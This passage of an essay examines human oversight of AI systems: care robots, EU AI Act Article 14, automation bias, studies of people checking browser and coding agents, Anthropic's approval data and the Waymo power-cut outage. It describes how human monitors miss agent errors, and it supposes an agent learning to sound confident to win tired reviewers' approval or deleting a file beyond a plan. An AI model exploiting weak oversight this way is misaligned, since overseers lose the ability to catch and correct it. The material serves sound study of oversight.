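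Parks also suggests asking whether the caring interaction could still happen without the AI, even if more slowly. If it couldn't, the technology is starting to replace care. This test works for a robot that has displaced morning visits, because nobody would come if it broke. It gives the wrong answer for someone who can speak only through a speech device. She couldn't talk to her carer without the device, but it makes their relationship possible. A better test would be whether the technology has removed people who would otherwise be there.

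Retiring a system deserves as much thought as launching it. Parks cites longitudinal research suggesting that older adults may become lonelier when someone takes a companion robot away. The main source is a pilot study, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it would be reckless for the agency to abruptly take away Margaret's robot because a contract had expired.

### Chosen and imposed dependence

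Each of these methods could thoroughly describe Margaret's dependence on the robot without establishing whether she agreed to it. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* addresses this problem. It analysed 90 papers, selected from 605, on how technology affects disabled people's social lives, and found that researchers often treated autonomy as doing things without help. In one project, a smartwatch system meant to make children more autonomous reduced their parents' involvement, even when the children preferred to work with them.

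The study's distinction between relying on others and choosing to do so leads to two separate questions: whether a person acts alone or with others, and whether she has recognised authority over the terms, which the study calls "relational sovereignty". Dependence then means living on terms that someone else has set, and it can happen to a person who is entirely alone. Margaret could find herself in any of four positions:

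| | Others set the terms | Margaret sets the terms, and others respect them |
|---|---|---|
| **Without direct human help** | The agency cancels her morning visits because she has a robot | She washes without a care worker, and can ask for the visits back |
| **With other people** | The robot tells her daughter about every missed tablet, and Margaret can't stop it | She and her daughter agree which alerts to send, and she can change her mind |

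The study recommends moving Margaret to the right in the table, whereas a designer who wanted only to increase her independence would move her up. The study would also let her define success. The agency may measure it by doses taken on time, while she cares more about staying awake for choir practice.

This requires a decision about who may pause, correct or retire the robot. One reasonable arrangement would be:

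| Power | Who holds it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Margaret; anyone present who sees danger; the agency, if it finds a fault | Margaret needs no reason. Anyone else must tell her at once. The fall alarm stays on unless she turns that off too |
| Correct | Margaret, for routines and alerts; the pharmacist, for the tablet schedule; the manufacturer, for software | Margaret can read a record of every change. The manufacturer repeats its safety tests after an update |
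| Retire | Margaret, at any time; the agency, if the robot is unsafe or no longer helps | The agency gives notice unless there is danger, arranges other help and deletes recordings it has no duty to keep |

If Margaret becomes unable to make some of these decisions, a person she has already chosen could make only those for her. Forgetting a tablet wouldn't be a reason to take away her say over who sees the camera footage.

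Margaret's authority also has limits, which the study covers less because it concentrates on disabled users. The care worker has a life of her own, so Margaret can't insist on a visit at three in the morning. The neighbour may get tired of opening boxes. As Kittay points out, carers have claims too, so the people who support Margaret should have a say in what the robot requires of them.

The study drew on English-language research, mostly from wealthy countries. It offers a way to analyse designs but no evidence that any one design improves lives. Still, a buyer can easily ask a company the study's question, "Do they get to decide?", and should worry if the answer is vague.

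### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for the systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A provider, broadly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
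- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

In coactive design terms, the first and third abilities depend on observability, and the last two on directability. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, so Article 14 doesn't require somebody to watch every system continuously. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority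 and support.

Margaret's robot wouldn't automatically count as high-risk, but it might if it inferred her emotions from her face or voice, or if its AI was a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment. Parks describes emotion recognition in schools and workplaces as high-risk, but the Act bans most of it there and classifies it as high-risk in other settings.

Whether anyone has to appoint an overseer also depends on who obtained the robot. If the agency lends it to Margaret, the agency must appoint a suitable one. If she buys it for herself, nobody has that duty, because she is using it privately and the Act doesn't treat her as a "deployer". The manufacturer would still have to build in the means of oversight.

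Under the 2024 text, Article 14 applies to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Anyone who needs to comply should therefore check the amended law rather than rely on the original dates.

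Article 14 covers only the period of use. Other articles require providers to manage risks throughout a system's lifecycle and to monitor it after sale. These duties protect Margaret's safety and rights, but they don't give her a say in whether the robot comes into her home or when it leaves.

### Command and negotiation

A stop button gives a person the final say over a machine. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct makes that principle central. According to THE Journal's report *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and success at a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and let a task fail if the only way to finish it was to get around a rule. When Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, it had not yet used it in training.

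Rules of this kind are easy to state and fairly easy to test, and they work when there is no time for discussion. Their weakness is that "human control" doesn't specify which human. Suppose Margaret's son-in-law sets up the robot and keeps the administrator's password. He worries that she will wander, so he tells the robot to lock the front door at six. A robot that obeys him is under human control, but it stops Margaret from leaving her own home.

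In *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, Alfrink (2025) treats AI as part of a set of human practices and relations, and proposes seven preliminary principles for designing it. Four concern the finished system, which should allow human override, provide information about how it works, have an interface that doesn't manipulate people, and support groups as well as individuals. The other three concern the design process, during which the people involved should reflect on how AI changes their idea of autonomy, study the effects of actual systems, and negotiate what they expect from one another.

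Alfrink doesn't say who should prevail if the negotiation fails. In Margaret's case it should usually be Margaret, since it is her home. The family could settle this before the robot arrives, and the manufacturer could then build the robot so that an administrator can't use it to confine her. In an emergency, though, such as when the robot is about to run over her foot, it should stop for anyone who shouts.

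## Can people oversee machines continuously and well?

Most overseers watch a machine that is nearly always right, and they have to notice its rare mistakes, work out what has gone wrong, and act in time. This is harder than shouting at a robot that is about to run over your foot, when you can see the danger and the robot stops at once. For more than forty years, psychologists and engineers have studied how well people oversee machines that rarely fail, first in aircraft and industrial plants and now with robotaxis and software agents.

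### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. In a chemical plant, that usually meant watching the controls and taking over when something went wrong.

Bainbridge pointed out that automation makes both tasks harder. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand loses the skill of running it, and she loses track of what it has been doing for the past hour, which she needs to know where to start. Bainbridge also cited research on vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in,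 may need the greatest investment in training operators.

Overseers are also prone to automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 46%.

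In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested the idea that two judges are better than one, a common defence of oversight, by pooling 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or machine, did better alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly, a program 90%, and the doctor using the program 86%. The program helps the doctor, but her patients would get more correct diagnoses from the program alone.

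Combining people with machines tended to improve performance where people were better at the task and to reduce it where the machine was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they tested older machines. If the pattern still holds, adding a person will reduce accuracy on more tasks as machines improve, unless that person can tell when they are right and the machine is wrong.

### Checking an agent's work

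An overseer has much more to check when a software agent acts than when a system makes a single suggestion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

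The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The tasks differed between the designs, so this is only a rough comparison. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent's plan was sensible without showing that it made a mistake in carrying it out.

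For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the old interface and four with the new. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

The researchers reported their results as Hedges' *g*, which is calculated by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a result from the average) and shrinking the result slightly to correct for a small sample. When participants caught an error, they took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so *g* is −41 ÷ 62, or about −0.66, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

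| Measure | Old interface | New interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments overall | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new interface, up from 35. The published averages imply that this gain came entirely from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers. With either interface, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers. They caught errors faster with the new interface, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right. One possible reason is that the checklist showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. With so few participants,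 the intervals are wide, and the one for the change in accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain.

Confidence was also a poor guide in a larger experiment on programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants had been told the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. When they failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

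Time was a better sign of good checking. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who counted keystrokes and clicks would learn little about who was overseeing well.

Programming skill also mattered, as Bainbridge would have expected, and practice at delegating to AI agents evidently didn't replace it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

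Two other tasks contained an obvious defect, which made the checks fail. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop may be smaller, but the results suggest that the alertness people feel after seeing a machine fail may not last long.

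### How often do people stop an agent?

Companies that sell agents can observe oversight on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take actions such as running a command. Most of these requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless.

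To find out how well people oversee machines, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

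The testers would have added little to the automatic check, which is especially discouraging for defenders of human approval. The testers stopped only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most human approvals with the automatic check, so it had a stake in them. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. Even so, people would have to do much better in real work to match the automatic check. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

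Users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents before starting work. Some of these rejections must reflect a user's preferences rather than a danger she has spotted, but they show that she is making a decision. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of oversight with 48 participants on live websites and found a similar advantage for planning. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people using these strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible.

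It therefore seems better to ask for a person's judgment about what the agent should do than to ask for it at every step. Some programmers already work this way. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits for their agents and planned with them in advance, as well as watching them work and reviewing the results. But a good plan can give false reassurance. A user who approves a plan to tidy up a folder may not expect the agent to delete the only copy of a file.

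People also change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. According to earlier Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving actions (human in the loop) to watching for trouble (human on the loop). These figures don't show whether experienced users oversee the agent better, because nobody knows how many problems they missed.

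### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but some waited for a remote agent's confirmation before going. Waymo had introduced this confirmation step as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

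Waymo later gave California's utilities regulator a timeline, which the mayor's text messages, published in Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), help to fill in:

- *Noon:* Cars began to meet dark traffic lights, and for several hours they had no notable trouble.
- *About 3 pm:* Waymo started calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power.
- *About 5 pm:* Requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Agents fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.
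- *5:46 pm:* Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire.
- *About 5:55 pm:* Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or sending them back to the depot.
- *8:24 pm:* After several more texts and a phone call, Mawakana wrote to the mayor that all the locations were clear.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and they stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a later city hearing, but it apparently counted each stop as a separate car. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of all stops; people had to retrieve it after the rest.

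Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The failures still seriously harmed the emergency response. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

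Waymo hasn't published how many requests its agents received each minute, but invented figures can show how a queue like this grows. Suppose 70 agents are on duty and each needs 30 seconds to answer a request. They can clear 140 requests a minute, so waits stay short if 100 arrive each minute. If 200 arrive, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a request then will wait more than four minutes.

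The queue can't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send a new request. But by the time it stops growing, much of the fleet is standing still. If requests fell back to 100 a minute after those ten minutes, the queue would shrink by 40 a minute, so the agents would need another 15 minutes to clear it.

Waymo can usually manage with one agent for dozens of cars because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. The power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Smith, the legal scholar who questioned the cars' Level 4 label, suspects that poor handling of the queue of requests may have added to the delay. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who deals with each car separately might answer a request from a car that can't move until someone frees the one in front.

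A company in this position can add people or reduce the number of requests. In the invented example, it would need at least 100 agents on duty, or about 30% fewer requests, to keep up. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the government should make sure that companies have backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Koopman, the self-driving safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

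Waymo mainly chose to reduce its cars' requests for help. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, and its cars use this information to cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also set up an internal alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. These changes reduce the advice people give to individual cars and make it easier for managers to use their authority over the whole fleet.

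The cars got stuck partly because they were waiting for people, and Waymo's remedy was to have them wait less. This is a problem for the assumption that more human involvement makes a machine safer. Whether the change is safe overall depends on how often an agent's answer had stopped a car from making a mistake at a dark traffic light, which Waymo hasn't said.

### Wrong answers and remote driving

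An overseer who answers in time can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the agent answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

The software was right to hesitate, but the human agent's answer led it to break the law. Its ability to reject advice is a weak safeguard when it has requested help with something it can't determine itself. Senator Edward J. Markey's office wondered whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, and so was not one of the overseas workers who most concern the senator. Ordinary drivers did no better. Six vehicles passed the bus in total,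 including one that followed the Waymo car.

Austin's school district had reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses that school year. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over the problem, a step that can lead to a recall, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

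Remote staff can also make mistakes when they drive a car themselves, as Tesla allows. The company's crash reports to the regulator describe two low-speed collisions in Austin, in July 2025 and January 2026, after a remote worker had taken over the driving. One car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence, and the other hit a barrier at a construction site. The crash rate is unknown because Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its staff drive cars remotely.

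A remote driver sees the road slightly late. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At ten miles an hour, Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla didn't tell Markey how long its delays are. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American agents and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. These delays matter less because Waymo's agents don't steer.

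### Is the human in the loop an impossible job?

Louise Amoore, the geographer from whom Moffat took the idea that the human in the loop is impossible, raises a more basic problem than staffing or training. In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), she argues that people who call for a human in the loop imagine someone who stands outside the algorithm, can see what it is doing and can answer for the decision. Amoore thinks no such position exists, because an algorithm's output already contains the judgments of many people, including those who labelled its data, those whose behaviour the data recorded, and those who decided how high a score should trigger an alert.

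A border officer who sees a traveller's risk score can let him through or stop him, but she can't recover the uncertainties and alternatives that the program discarded to produce a single number. The score also affects what she notices, and if it is high, his nervousness may look like guilt.

Amoore is right that the officer doesn't judge the case from outside the system, and this is a good reason not to make her solely responsible for the result. But the officer can still be useful. She may ask the traveller why he bought his ticket at the last minute and learn that his mother is ill, information the program could not have had. She can then correct the score without understanding how the program calculated it, if she has time to ask and her superiors let her act on the answer.

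The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that soldiers have that time or freedom. In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control, she argues that AI targeting systems leave the operator little room for moral judgment. The systems work faster than a person can deliberate, and they present human beings as objects to classify. The operator becomes part of a process designed to find and strike targets quickly. The operator can formally refuse, but the process makes approval the normal response.

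Anthropic's testers usually approved a dangerous command, even though they were under much less pressure than military operators, so Schwarz's worry is reasonable. Armies could reduce the pressure by limiting how many targets an operator reviews in an hour, but a commander who bought the system for its speed has a strong incentive not to. Schwarz's argument is therefore more persuasive as a prediction of what armies will do than as a proof that no operator could ever exercise judgment.

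Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, share much of this pessimism about current practice. They extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents all day use their skills less and grow tired of approving things. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, the agent will learn to sound that way.

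Their answer is to support overseers much better. Among other things, they suggest that developers and employers:

- have the overseer record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation;
- group related actions together, so that she reviews a complete piece of work instead of fifty separate requests;
- give her breaks, rotate her between tasks and share long jobs between several people;
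- have her regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that she keeps the skill;
- plant known errors in the agent's work, and give her a rest or more training if she misses them;
- make sure that she doesn't benefit from approving the work, and remove targets that reward her for approving more of it.

The last suggestion is easy to overlook. A manager who tells a reviewer to check the agent's work carefully, but judges her by how many pieces she finishes each day, is in effect telling her to approve them.

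Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives its user a page to read, whereas an agent takes a long series of actions that its user has to follow as they happen. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations take attention to read too and can increase misplaced trust. The results of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study fit this argument well. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, partly because developers often train models on human ratings, which get worse as the raters get tired.

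If Anthropic's automatic check catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, money may be better spent on improving the software than on rest breaks for reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues would use automatic checks for tasks that don't require judgment and keep people for those that do. That seems sensible, but someone still has to notice when the automatic check fails. Because it rarely fails, that person will be doing the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain.

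Passi and Ranjit Singh (2026) make a related argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They say an overseer needs adequate knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of what it does, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. They think the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them must share the work of providing these conditions, because individual users can't create them for themselves.

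In San Francisco, the remote agents could see the intersections and knew what to do, but they couldn't respond to every car in time. Telling them to be more careful would have made the queue longer. Only their employer could have hired more of them, changed when the cars asked for help, or suspended the service earlier.

### Does relational ethics predict these failures?

Moffat expected a lone human monitor to have little effect on complex decisions, and much of this evidence supports him. But Bainbridge predicted the failures forty years earlier and in more detail, using facts about attention and skill, without relying on any view about whether moral significance lies in relations.

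Relational ethics is more useful for noticing who else a failure affects. A study of how accurately Waymo's agents answer questions would leave out the dispatchers who spent hours on the phone, the firefighters who had to deal with stationary cars, and the patient waiting for the ambulance. None of them had agreed to help run a robotaxi service. Smith argues that emergency workers in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the industry. City officials told the hearing that removing the cars wasn't their responsibility, and Waymo agreed that it relied too much on emergency workers.

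Moffat wants more people involved continuously, from design to disposal. He doesn't recommend that a person confirm each difficult decision, which would have been bad advice in San Francisco. The findings about plans give him a little support, since people seem to contribute more before an agent acts than while it is acting. But those studies compared different moments in a single task. They didn't test whether involving community advocates in a system's design makes it safer five years later.

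The remedies have had little direct testing. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues doesn't report a trial of its proposals as a package. Some of the proposals are new, and others draw on earlier experiments. In some of those experiments, making people think before seeing an AI's advice reduced over-reliance, though users tended to like those systems less. The result from Dissanayake and colleagues also raises a doubt about planted errors. If an overseer's alertness fades after one correct task, an employer might have to plant so many errors that the overseer spends much of her day catching them.

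Planted errors and records of how long someone spends on each review are also forms of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit. An employer could use them to decide whom to dismiss rather than who needs a rest. Relational ethics gives a good reason to ask the overseers what the employer may record and who may see it.

An employer could test several of these remedies fairly cheaply. A company with 200 code reviewers could randomly assign half of them to rotate between tasks and spend one day a week programming without AI. After six months, it could plant the same faults in the work both groups review and compare how many each catches. To test the relational claim too, it would have to involve outsiders in designing the system for only some products, then count the problems that affect people who never chose to use it.
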